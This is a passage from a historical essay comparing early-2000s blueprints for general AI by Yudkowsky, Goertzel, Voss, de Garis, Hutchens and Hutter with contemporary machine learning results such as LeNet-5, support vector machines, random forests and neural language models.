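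At that stage Yudkowsky thought the idea was obvious and did not take it much further. Emil Gilliam, annoyed that Yudkowsky only read things he could find online, then bought him a book of psychological research on errors of judgment, which treated Bayes' rule as the correct answer that people failed to reach. Jaynes's *Probability theory* (2003) finally changed his mind. Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways to show that every legitimate method gave the same answer, and then find the illegitimate step in other people's solutions. Yudkowsky decided that his own theories of AI fell far short of this standard and threw them out.

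Yudkowsky gives no year for any of this after 2001, and warns that he has trouble remembering the order of events. In the comments on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, the donor of the book on judgment dates his annoyance to 2002 or 2003. Jaynes's book came out in 2003, though drafts had circulated for years. Yudkowsky put a long introduction to Bayes' rule online the same year. The change therefore probably happened in 2002 or 2003, around the time of the last blueprint or soon after it, so it can't explain much in the designs.

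Bayesian probability led Yudkowsky to abandon his Law of Pragmatism, which in 2001 treated the ability to state an idea mathematically as a sign that it was too simple. He came to see a lack of precision as a sign that he didn't understand an idea. He began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to minds that think about themselves and rewrite their own code. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks also convinced him that precise ideas could save years of inventing special cases.

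This brought Yudkowsky closer to some of the mathematics of machine learning, but probably further from the way its researchers worked. They tried methods that seemed promising and kept the ones that did well on new data. He resolved to stop doing things because they seemed like good ideas, and to accept a design only when he understood it well enough to see that no other would work. Few machine learning methods could meet that standard, and neural networks certainly could not. He wrote his scornful posts about neural networks in the same autumn as his account of the conversion.

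Someone can accept Bayesian probability as the standard for inference without knowing which methods will meet it. Companies train language models to give a high probability to the word that comes next, for example, and a Bayesian can approve of that goal without a theory of what the weights do. One commenter on *My Bayesian Enlightenment* had just given a talk about a Bayesian method for predicting what genes do. Its developers had assumed that certain pieces of evidence were independent, because they didn't expect a correlation and the full calculation would have been difficult. The commenter preferred an imperfect answer that a computer could find to a perfect one that it couldn't.

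Another comment in the thread defended the ideal as a guide to better approximations, and compared it to the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on a heat engine's efficiency and which, the comment argued, is useful to understand when building a locomotive. Carnot's theory probably does help, but people had already been running steam locomotives without it for twenty years when Sadi Carnot published it in 1824.

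## Designs of the same years that put learning at the centre

Others besides Yudkowsky and Goertzel were trying to build a general intelligence around 2000. Peter Voss and Hugo de Garis worked on systems that would get nearly all their abilities from learning or simulated evolution. Jason Hutchens led a team that wanted a program to learn conversation statistically, and Marcus Hutter wrote an equation for an ideal learner. Their work helps show whether the early designers distrusted learning in general or only some ways of doing it.

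### Voss's network of stored patterns

In August 2002, Voss, who had estimated that almost everyone in AI was on the wrong track, published his own design in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). He defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, and thought that what a system already knows matters much less. His company, Adaptive A.I., was building a prototype with no database of facts and no hand-written skills. Everything the program learned would go into a single network of nodes and links.

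Voss kept some of the algorithms secret, but the main steps are clear:

1. The program's senses turn whatever is in front of it into a list of numbers.
2. The program looks for the stored pattern most like the new one.
3. If the two are close enough, it merges them by "nudging". If not, it stores the new pattern separately.
4. It later deletes patterns that turn out not to matter.

Suppose the program has stored an object's size and speed as (10, 20), with a tolerance of 3. An object at (12, 21) is √5 ≈ 2.2 away, so the program might move the stored pattern a tenth of the way towards it, to (10.2, 20.1). An object at (30, 5) is far outside the tolerance, so the program gives it a new node.

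Researchers call this approach lazy learning, because the program mostly stores examples and generalises only when it has to. Voss also took an idea from Growing Neural Gas, a 1995 method that adds nodes where they are needed to fit the data. Links recorded which patterns occurred together or in sequence, and activation spread along them much as it did in Webmind. Other links connected situations to actions, and rewards strengthened or weakened these links.

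Voss called this a connectionist design, but it avoided backpropagation. He considered backpropagation one of the most powerful ways to learn from labelled examples but badly suited to learning a little at a time. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs by the weights *a* and *b* and add the results. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, it correctly outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 1), but it outputs 0.5 for (1, 0), where the correct output is also 1. Training on this second example raises *a* to 1, which corrects the error but changes the output for (1, 1) to 1.5. The weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would fit both examples, but training reaches them only if it keeps returning to the first. Voss's program could store the second example without changing what it had stored for the first.

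This was an advantage, and companies still do most of a language model's training before they release it, partly because of this problem. But a memory of examples needs a good measure of similarity. Suppose a white picture contains a black vertical line, 100 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 200 pixels, while erasing it changes only 100. A program that compares pixels will therefore rate the picture as more similar to a blank page than to the same line slightly moved. Good features solve this problem, but Voss's design relied on programmable feature extractors in the senses. The program could adjust them, but Voss described no way for it to learn a whole stack of features from raw data, as LeNet-5 already did.

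In the planned tests, the program would watch over a simulated building, name at least a hundred objects, and find its way through a maze. Voss acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times, but he wanted his to do all of them without being programmed for any particular task. An ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory could already process several patterns a second against more than a million stored features.

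Voss intended to reach the level of an animal first. He thought language and logic were elaborations of the same basic abilities, and that working on them too early was "a costly sideshow". AI companies later succeeded by starting with text instead, and their models learned to program and prove theorems without first reaching the level of an animal.

Voss also criticised Goertzel's Novamente, in a section he wrote with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They objected that programmers had written Novamente's high-level reasoning by hand instead of having the system learn it, so its symbols might have no connection to anything the system had experienced.

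### De Garis's machine for evolving brains

De Garis went further than Voss and wanted to evolve the circuits themselves. In the late 1980s he began using genetic algorithms to design neural networks, and he got a pair of simulated stick legs to walk. He then added evolved networks to a simulated four-legged animal, one for each behaviour, but his Macintosh became too slow after about a dozen. In 1992 he heard about chips whose circuits users can rewire by loading a string of bits. He realised that if the string could be random, a machine could evolve circuits directly in hardware.

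The result was the CAM-Brain Machine, which de Garis described in a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's edited volume. It grew each network inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or about 14,000. A string of roughly 100,000 bits determined where the neurons were and which way their fibres grew. The neurons exchanged one-bit signals, each of which raised or lowered the receiving neuron's counter by 1. A neuron fired when its count passed a threshold, usually 2.

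To evolve a circuit, the machine grew about 100 candidates from different strings, scored how closely each one's output matched a target, discarded the worst, and copied the best with random changes. It repeated this for several hundred generations, which took a few seconds. Backpropagation can't train circuits of one-bit signals, for the same reason it couldn't train Webmind's AND units. Evolution can, but it gets only one score from each test, so the machine had to grow and test tens of thousands of circuits to produce one module of about a thousand neurons.

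| Feature | Stated scale |
|---|---|
| Programmable chips | 72 |
| Modules in a complete brain | Up to 64,000 |
| Neurons in a complete brain | 75 million |
| Cell updates per second | 130 billion |

The complete brain was supposed to control a robot kitten with 23 motors. People would have to decide what each module should do and how to connect it to the others. De Garis allowed half an hour of an engineer's time per module, which comes to 32,000 hours, or 16 people working for two years. For a brain with a million modules, he expected to need about 250 people.

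None of this happened. De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which received its machine in the summer of 2000. His team had only started evolving single modules when Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001. Starlab had not finished paying for the machine, and the builder switched it off over the internet. The builder also stopped updating the software for the four existing machines once the money ran out, and in July 2002 de Garis wrote that none of them worked properly. By then he was at Utah State University, planning a successor with a billion neurons and hoping to raise a million dollars for it.

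In April 2001, two months before the bankruptcy, Goertzel found the work fascinating but thought that de Garis had no clear account of how such hardware would produce intelligence. He compared the hardware with the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer that Danny Hillis had designed hoping to build a thinking machine. Goertzel suggested that de Garis's machine might be useful inside Webmind as a component for evolving programs.

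He was right about this machine, and de Garis more or less agreed, writing in his 2002 postscript that the greatest challenge was still to work out how thousands of pattern recognisers and motion controllers should fit together. The machine had room for 75 million neurons, but there was no plan for what most of them would do.

Goertzel's objection has not held up well as a general rule, though. The researchers who later trained large networks on graphics chips also had powerful hardware and little theory of mind, but they had backpropagation and a single measure of error, which both de Garis and Webmind lacked. De Garis scored each module separately, against a target that somebody had to invent, and had no way to improve the modules together once they were connected. A training method for the whole brain would probably have helped him more than a theory of mind.

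### Hutchens and the statistics of conversation

Hutchens had been Goertzel's colleague at the University of Western Australia. By 2001 he headed engineering at Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, a small Israeli company that wanted to build a program people could talk to. Goertzel considered the company a direct competitor, and criticized it for having a very small team and for working on statistical learning of language "rather than on deep cognition, semantics, and so forth".

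That is a rival's one-sentence summary, so it gives little detail about how the program worked. Hutchens's earlier program MegaHAL, a chatbot from the late 1990s, better illustrates the methods available. It learned which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in what people typed to it, and used this to build replies. If "the bank raised its" has occurred ten times, followed by "rates" in six, such a program gives "rates" a probability of 60%.

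Most word sequences never occur in the data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences of four words, and a billion words of text can contain at most one in ten million of them. A program trained on "the bank raised its rates" therefore can't use that example to predict what follows "the lender raised its", because it doesn't represent the similarity between banks and lenders. It also uses only the last few words to make each prediction.

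If the company's program worked in a similar way, Goertzel was right that it would not lead to a mind. But he was wrong to treat statistical learning and cognition as if a program could have only one of them. Counting helps a program predict the text after "17 × 24 =" only if that exact problem is in the data. Given enough problems like this, a program that can multiply will predict better than one that can't, so training for better predictions can favour learning to multiply. Language models acquired a good deal of their reasoning this way.

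Of the engineering projects here, Hutchens's probably had the goal closest to what eventually worked, but it had nothing like the data, computing power or network architecture needed to succeed. Goertzel had some practical reason for his doubts, since his team had also tried to learn language from texts and given up.

### Hutter's equation

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter described an ideal learner and left the question of how to build it for later. He combined two existing theories. Decision theory specifies the best action for someone who knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, specifies how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it. Hutter replaced the known probabilities in decision theory with Solomonoff's predictions. He later named the result AIXI.

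AIXI acts in a series of cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line. Here the parentheses after each "max" and the first sums show what they range over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes only programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

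- k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- q is a computer program that might be producing everything the agent experiences.
- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The condition on q means that, given the agent's actions, q outputs exactly these observations and rewards.
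- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves a program's weight for every extra bit.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards adds up the possible outcomes, counting each according to its weight.
- Each "max" picks the best action, and "arg max" means the action itself rather than the reward it leads to. The two alternate because the agent acts, the world responds, and the agent acts again.

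Suppose only one cycle is left and only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Going left earns 1 point if the shorter program is correct, going right earns 5 points if the longer one is correct, and either move earns nothing otherwise. Going left therefore earns 8/9 ≈ 0.89 points on average and going right earns 5/9 ≈ 0.56, so AIXI goes left. If the reward on the right were 10 points, going right would earn 1.11 on average and AIXI would go right.

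AIXI learns by dropping every program that made a wrong prediction. This is Bayes' rule, with the programs' weights as prior probabilities. Hutter gave Bayesian inference a much bigger role than Yudkowsky or Goertzel did. AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world and no built-in senses, concepts or logic. Hutter expected most of these to emerge because they help the agent earn reward.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. It would have to consider infinitely many programs and, more fundamentally, some of them run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. Suppose a 20-bit program has run for a trillion steps without output. It may produce output on the next step or never, and a program that short has enough weight to change which action is best. A computer could keep improving its estimate by running more programs for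 longer, but it could not in general determine when the estimate was good enough to act on.

Hutter also designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this version, AIXI*tl*, which runs only programs of up to *l* bits, each for up to *t* steps per cycle. Each cycle takes time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and each program runs for a single step, a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years per cycle.

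Hutter answered the complaint that AIXI is useless by presenting it as a definition of what AI is trying to achieve. He argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely. This is a fair defence, but the definition doesn't guarantee that AIXI will do well in every environment. In one of Hutter's own examples, the agent's first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure, and nothing indicates which action leads to which. No agent can do well both in that world and in one where the outcomes are swapped. Hutter's proof shows only that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some.

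Hutter's design is also a clear example of what Yudkowsky called physics envy. Hutter compared his theory to string theory, presenting it as a candidate for the grand unification of AI. Yudkowsky could reasonably have replied that an equation nobody can compute doesn't show how to build anything. Goertzel and Pennachin were more impressed. They correctly concluded that if you accept a definition like Hutter's, the remaining problem is saving time and memory, though that may be nearly all the difficulty of AI.

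One approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a far smaller family of predictors and samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games by trial and error. In 2015 DeepMind published an algorithm that learned dozens of these games using a neural network trained by backpropagation.

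Hutter came closest to anticipating language models in 2006, when he launched a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well. If it gives the next word a probability of 1/2, it can store that word in one bit, but a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Hutter argued that the best possible compressor of an encyclopedia would have to understand its contents. Companies now train language models to reduce essentially the same quantity, the number of bits needed per word.

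### The designs in one volume

The book that Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007 allows a rough comparison of these designs, since many of its chapters date from 2002 and 2003. Besides the designs already described, the eleven chapters after the introduction include two by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland whose research group included Hutter. Schmidhuber's OOPS searches for programs that solve a series of problems, dividing its time among candidate programs and reusing earlier solutions. His Gödel machine rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and is the closest design in the book to a seed AI. Lukasz Kaiser also proposed searching for programs, and Vladimir Red'ko evolved populations of simple agents controlled by small neural networks.

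| Design | What comes from learning, search or evolution | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's AIXI | All knowledge of the world | One equation and a source of reward |
| Schmidhuber's OOPS | Programs that solve problems | A programming language and a series of tasks |
| Voss's network | Patterns, associations and actions | Senses, basic features and learning rules |
| De Garis's CAM-Brain | The circuit inside each module | Each module's task and the connections between modules |
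| Red'ko's agents | The agents' networks and behaviour | A simulated world and rules for breeding |
| Wang's NARS | Beliefs and the evidence for them | Rules of inference |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's Novamente | Concepts, links and procedures | About two dozen mental processes |
| Yudkowsky's 2002 design | Concepts and knowledge | Senses and the machinery of thought |

Learning is important in every design in the table, including Yudkowsky's. The designs differ mainly in how much people have to build before learning can start. Keith Hoyes's chapter is the only one that fits the table badly, because it bases the mind on simulating three-dimensional scenes.

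Backpropagation was marginal in these designs, but learning in general was not. As the editors describe them, none of the designs is a large network trained by backpropagation on a lot of data. The designers had different reasons for this. Yudkowsky wanted a mind that could read its own code, Voss wanted one that could learn continuously, and de Garis had chosen circuits that only evolution could train.

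The book is not a fair sample of everyone who was interested in general intelligence. Its editors acknowledged that they had left out some significant researchers, and Hutchens has no chapter. The editors also had a competing design of their own, Novamente. They thought it had an excellent chance of success, but allowed that general intelligence might come from "methods totally unrelated to those described here".

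## Machine learning research of 1998–2002 compared with the blueprints

Backpropagation had a small role in most designs for a general intelligence around 2000, and many machine learning researchers were also losing interest in it. Yudkowsky and Goertzel held something like the usual expert view of neural networks, but for different reasons. The researchers who gave up on networks mostly took up other statistical methods, which the blueprints used little, and they chose between methods by comparing how many errors each made.

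### Reading handwritten digits

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that people would have to program thought by hand. Two months later, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, argued nearly the opposite in a much narrower field. Their main message was that people could build better pattern recognisers by "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics".

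Until then, programmers had usually written the part of a recogniser that extracts features, such as loops and strokes, and trained only the part that sorts the features into classes, so they had to design new features for every new problem. LeNet-5 learned both parts from the pixels. Its first layer detected six features, each at 28 × 28 positions in the image, which took 4,704 units. Each unit had 26 connections, 25 to a 5 × 5 patch of pixels and one to a constant, for a total of 122,304. Units that detected the same feature shared their weights, so the layer had only 6 × 26 = 156 weights to learn. The whole network had 345,308 connections and about 60,000 adjustable weights.

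The team also took care over the test. An American standards agency had collected digits from two groups, census employees, who wrote neatly, and high-school students, who didn't. The agency meant people to train on the first group and test on the second. LeCun and colleagues mixed the groups, so that the results would not depend on who happened to be in which set, and made sure that no student's handwriting appeared in both training and testing. They trained on 60,000 digits and tested on 10,000 others:

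| Method | Errors on the test digits |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the pixels | 12% |
| Most similar stored examples | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network with 300 middle units | 4.7% |
| Standard support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained with distorted copies as well | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined | 0.7% |

The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to mean much. A method that makes 80 errors on 10,000 digits would make roughly 9 more or fewer by chance on another sample of the same size, a difference of 0.09 percentage points in the error rate. So in 1998 the best networks and the best support vector machine were about equally accurate at this task, although the support vector machine needed far more computation.

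LeCun and colleagues printed all 82 digits that LeNet-5 got wrong after training with the distorted copies. Some were ambiguous even to people. Others were easy to read but in a style rare in the training data, so the team predicted that more data would help. Five years later, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt tested nearly the same idea in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They warped the training digits to imitate small wobbles of the hand, and a simple convolutional network then had an error rate of 0.4%, the best result so far. Its first layer had learned five features that looked like detectors for edges, ink and intersections. In Yudkowsky's 2002 design, programmers were supposed to write detectors of this kind.

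The network was also used commercially in a system that read millions of bank cheques a month. Different parts of the system found the amount on the cheque, cut it into characters, recognised them, and checked that the result made sense. Engineers normally built such parts separately and then adjusted some of the settings by hand until the whole system worked. LeCun and colleagues called this manual adjustment extremely tedious and "almost certainly suboptimal". They instead made every part respond smoothly to small changes, so that backpropagation could carry an error in the final amount back through all of them.

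Three years later, Goertzel still planned to begin by tuning Webmind one module at a time, the procedure LeCun and colleagues had tried to replace. He could not easily have copied their solution, because reasoning rules and evolved programs don't respond smoothly to small changes. But a published method for training a system's many parts together existed by 1998, at least for parts that do respond smoothly.

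### Sorting news stories

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Suppose two ordinary messages contain the word "prize" 0 and 1 times, and two spam messages contain it 5 and 7 times. Any cut-off between 1 and 5 separates them. The method sets it at 3, as far as possible from the nearest message on each side, so a new message that differs a little from the old ones will still end up in the right class. The same idea works with 10,000 words instead of one, and with some extra mathematics the boundary can also curve.

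In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), Joachims applied the method to Reuters news stories. He trained on 9,603 stories and tested on 3,299, with 90 topics such as wheat, crude oil and interest rates. He scored each method by its break-even point, where the percentage of relevant stories it finds equals the percentage of its selections that are correct. For example, if 100 stories are about wheat and a program selects 100 stories, 80 of them about wheat, both percentages are 80 and so is its score.

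Naive Bayes, a common older method, scored 72.0, and the support vector machine scored 86.4. The best older method compared each story with similar stored ones. The support vector machine beat it on 63 of the 90 topics and tied on 19. On a collection of medical abstracts, the support vector machine beat it in all 23 categories, averaging 66.0 against 59.1. Joachims chose the support vector machine's settings from the training data but reported the older methods at whichever settings did best on the test data. This gave the older methods an advantage, which makes his result more convincing.

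He also ranked the words in the Reuters stories by how much information each gave about whether a story concerned company takeovers. A classifier that could use only the words ranked from 4,001 to 9,962 still did much better than chance. Thousands of words each carried a little information, and no programmer would have thought to write them all down. Yudkowsky also thought that people should not type in knowledge, but he expected a mind to get it by forming concepts one at a time, and he made no provision for thousands of weak clues that do not combine into a concept.

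Joachims's scores are not comparable with the 98% accuracy that Goertzel reported for Webmind's text classifier, because Goertzel specified neither the documents nor the scoring method. Researchers used measures like the break-even point because accuracy can be misleading when a topic is rare. If only 3% of stories are about wheat, a program that never applies the label "wheat" is 97% accurate on that topic but finds none of the wheat stories.

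Joachims tested four older methods, none of them a neural network. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998), a study from Microsoft, mentions neural networks as one of seven kinds of method that people had applied to the problem. In text categorization, networks were an ordinary tool that excited few people.

### How neural networks stood in the field

Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They cited the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference, which neural network research had helped to create. In 2000 its organisers pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted. Submissions whose titles mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational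 methods (a way of approximating difficult probability calculations) did better than average.

Simard and colleagues are a good source for what people in the field were hearing, but they give no figures. Such a correlation also doesn't show that referees were prejudiced, because the better researchers may have been the ones who moved on to newer subjects. One of the most important neural network papers of the period, on predicting words, was accepted at NIPS that same year with "Neural" in its title.

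The largest study of the question, *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), collected 106,278 publications that used the vocabulary of neural networks and 65,522 that used the vocabulary of symbolic AI, such as "expert system" and "theorem prover". It tracked which group of works other authors cited more, and found that the connectionist side had become clearly dominant by the mid-1990s. Yet it also describes 1995 to 2007 as a long winter for neural networks, with little funding and many rejected papers.

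Both can be true, because the citation count compares networks with symbolic AI and not with other kinds of statistical learning. *Neurons spike back*, the English version, lists search terms that would count an engineer who used an "artificial neural network" to predict the strength of concrete as a connectionist. Networks could be doing well in such applications while losing the argument among the people who invented learning methods. The count may also overstate the standing of networks in the 1990s, since the collection runs to 2018 and includes later authors writing about the pioneers.

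The evidence for the winter comes partly from three anonymous interviews with French computer scientists, recalling events from ten or twenty years earlier. One said that only five laboratories in the world could get these networks to train. He also remembered that when LeCun visited his laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him, so people had to volunteer. The story may be exaggerated, but it agrees with what Simard and colleagues wrote at the time.

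The main technical complaint was that neural networks are "not convex". In a convex problem, the errors form a single valley, and a method that always goes downhill will reach the bottom. The chain of two weights, *a* × *b* with a correct output of 1, shows why networks are different. Both *a* = *b* = 1 and *a* = *b* = −1 are perfect. In a convex problem, the point halfway between them would be perfect too, but here that point is *a* = *b* = 0, where the output is 0. Any other route between the two settings also crosses a point where *a* is 0, and so the output is 0. There are therefore two valleys with a ridge between them. These two are equally deep, but in a large network some valleys might be much shallower than others, and training could stop in one of those. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so users could prove that they had found the best solution.

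LeCun and colleagues had already answered this in 1998, though without a mathematical proof. They reported that poor local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, and admitted that the reason was "somewhat of a theoretical mystery". They were also puzzled that networks with far more weights than they seemed to need still did fairly well on new digits. They guessed that the weights stay small early in training, so that a large network starts out behaving like a much simpler one, but they wanted better theory and more evidence. Yudkowsky complained that people used networks without understanding them, and by their own account this was partly true even of leading researchers.

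*The Rebirth of Neural Networks* adds two more practical reasons for the decline. Companies such as Intel and Philips had built special chips for networks in the 1990s, but ordinary processors were improving so fast that the chips could not compete with software. People also thought networks had too few uses. Simard and colleagues blamed training's reputation as "arcane black magic", and wrote their paper largely to show that this reputation was undeserved.

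### Accuracy first, understanding later

Researchers in two lines of work that did well in these years held opposite views on whether a model should be understandable. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman published the random forests method. A decision tree classifies something through a series of questions, such as whether a message contains "prize" and then whether it comes from a known address. A forest combines hundreds of trees by majority vote. Suppose that three trees are each right 70% of the time, independently. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. Trees trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so Breiman trained each one on a different random sample and based each question on a choice among only a few randomly selected features.

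The votes of five hundred trees are much harder to interpret than a single tree. Breiman defended giving up interpretability for accuracy in a second paper that year, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". Statisticians in one culture assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and estimate its parameters. Those in the other treat the process as unknown and look for whatever predicts new cases best. Breiman thought that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and that it had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. He advised them to aim for accuracy first and then try to work out why the model was accurate.

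Breiman's policy is very nearly the one that Yudkowsky called "bad" in 2008, when he said that not knowing how your AI works is no reason for pride. Breiman had good reasons for it in statistics. A simple model that predicts poorly is probably wrong about the process, so being able to read it is of little use. His argument applies less well to a seed AI. A doctor who uses a random forest to predict which patients will relapse can check the predictions and stop using it if they get worse, but someone who lets a system redesign itself may not get to try again.

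Bayesian networks were much closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each fact to the facts that directly affect it. Despite the similar name, it is largely unrelated to a neural network. For thirty yes-or-no facts, each depending directly on only two others, the network needs at most 30 × 4 = 120 probabilities instead of about a billion. People can read the diagram, and a program can learn the probabilities, and sometimes the arrows, from data.

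Pearl, who did the most to develop Bayesian networks, had extended them to cause and effect by 2000. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. In Pearl's scheme, you represent the push by cutting the arrow from the air pressure to the needle and leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI needed this distinction between predicting and causing when it flashed its monitor to try to produce thunder.

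### A billion words

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker. They decided to train existing learning methods on much more text before trying to develop better methods or features. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". It needs no human labelling because well-edited text already contains the right answer, so a program can hide the word, predict it, and check the prediction against the original.

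Most researchers of the time compared their methods on a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used a billion, taken from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on newspaper text from a source they had kept out of training. For two of the word pairs, they gave these accuracies:

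| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| 1 billion words | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The extra text removed about two thirds of the errors on the first pair and nearly half of those on the second. Across ten sets of words and four learning methods, each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at a billion words. Even a very crude program that used only the word before and the word after kept improving. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should reconsider how it divided its spending between algorithms and text.

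They also tried to get the benefit without correct answers, by letting ten versions of a program label new text and keeping only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to about 97% with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million because the program was learning its own mistakes.

The result cast doubt on much machine learning research, since a comparison of methods on a million words might be a poor guide to which would be best on a billion. Nobody could get this kind of evidence by thinking about the structure of the mind. When Goertzel's team gave up on learning language from texts, they had no learning curve from which to judge whether the method was hopeless or just needed more data.

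Programs like Hutchens's MegaHAL could not use "the bank raised its rates" to predict what follows "the lender raised its", and more text alone does not solve this problem. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) addressed it with a network that represented each word as a short list of numbers. The network learned these lists by backpropagation while learning to predict the next word.

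In an invented example with two numbers per word, suppose that training has produced *bank* = (0.9, 0.1), *lender* = (0.8, 0.2) and *river* = (0.1, 0.9). The network scores "rates" as the next word by computing 2 × (first number) − 1 × (second number), which gives 1.7 after *bank*, 1.4 after *lender* and −0.7 after *river*. It turns each score *s* into a weight e^*s*, and divides by the total weight of all possible next words. If the other words have a total weight of 4, the probability of "rates" is 5.5/9.5 = 58% after *bank*, 4.1/8.1 = 50% after *lender* and 0.5/4.5 = 11% after *river*. Because training gave *lender* and *bank* similar numbers, the network can make a sensible prediction for *lender* even if the sentence never appeared in its training text.

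The network learned similar numbers for "banks" and "lenders" because similar words tended to follow them. On two collections of text, Bengio and colleagues' network did much better than the standard method of counting three-word sequences. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues submitted a longer journal version, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), in the same month that Yudkowsky announced his 2002 draft. The journal version used up to 14 million words of news, and training on them took about three weeks on 40 processors.

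Both blueprints considered how a symbol gets its meaning a central question, and this was a learned answer to it, though only a partial one, since the network had never seen a bank and couldn't have imagined one. Yudkowsky had described classical symbols as empty placeholders, but a symbol in this network contained its relations to thousands of others, and those relations affected what the system did next.

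### What Yudkowsky's draft cites

The bibliography of the 2002 draft has about 110 entries, mostly on psychology, vision, evolution and older AI. It includes none of this work by LeCun, Joachims, Breiman, Banko and Brill, or Bengio. Some of these omissions mean very little, because Breiman's papers and the one by Banko and Brill were less than a year old, and hardly anyone outside the field would have known about Bengio's network. But LeCun's article was four years old, ran to 47 pages in a leading engineering journal, and described a working system that learned its own layers of feature detectors. It was the most relevant work Yudkowsky left out, because he was proposing that programmers write such layers.

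Judging by the titles, the bibliography has only one work on artificial neural networks, a 1985 paper by John Hopfield and David Tank. Their network solved problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Hopfield and Tank calculated the connection strengths from the problem itself, rather than having the network learn them from examples, and the network then settled into an answer.

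Statistics had a slightly larger presence, with two works by Pearl. In a footnote about how a mind should represent its own actions, Yudkowsky used Pearl's idea of cutting arrows in a causal diagram. He took this as a way to think about causes and did not mention that programs could learn such diagrams from data.

### Two standards of evidence

The two groups differed on more than which methods they liked:

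| Question | Machine learning researchers | Authors of the blueprints |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as progress? | Fewer errors on new data | A design that covers more of what a mind does |
| Where does knowledge come from? | Examples, with some structure from the designer | The system's own experience, through machinery that people write |
| What does a failed test show? | That the method needs changing or needs more data | That parts are missing, badly tuned or not yet combined |
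| Is general intelligence a goal? | Seldom a stated one | Yes |

The two sides in the second row agreed more than the row suggests: both built in some prior knowledge, though they disagreed about how much. LeCun and colleagues wrote that no learning method can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task, and they put theirs into the connections of LeNet-5. Simard and colleagues pointed out that if you shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way and retrained an ordinary network, it would do exactly as well as before, because it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network has that information because its designers built it in.

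Machine learning research and the blueprints differed much more in how they dealt with failure. LeNet-5 got 82 digits wrong, its makers guessed the reason, and other researchers tested the guess and halved the error. When Webmind disappointed its makers, they had no way to tell whether the cause was slow code, a bad setting, a bug or a wrong theory of mind. Yudkowsky attributed the failures of earlier AI projects to oversimplified designs and their designers' psychology. He conceded that avoiding their mistakes would not prove his own theory right. It meant only that their failures were not evidence against his theory, and that if it failed too, it would be for a new reason.

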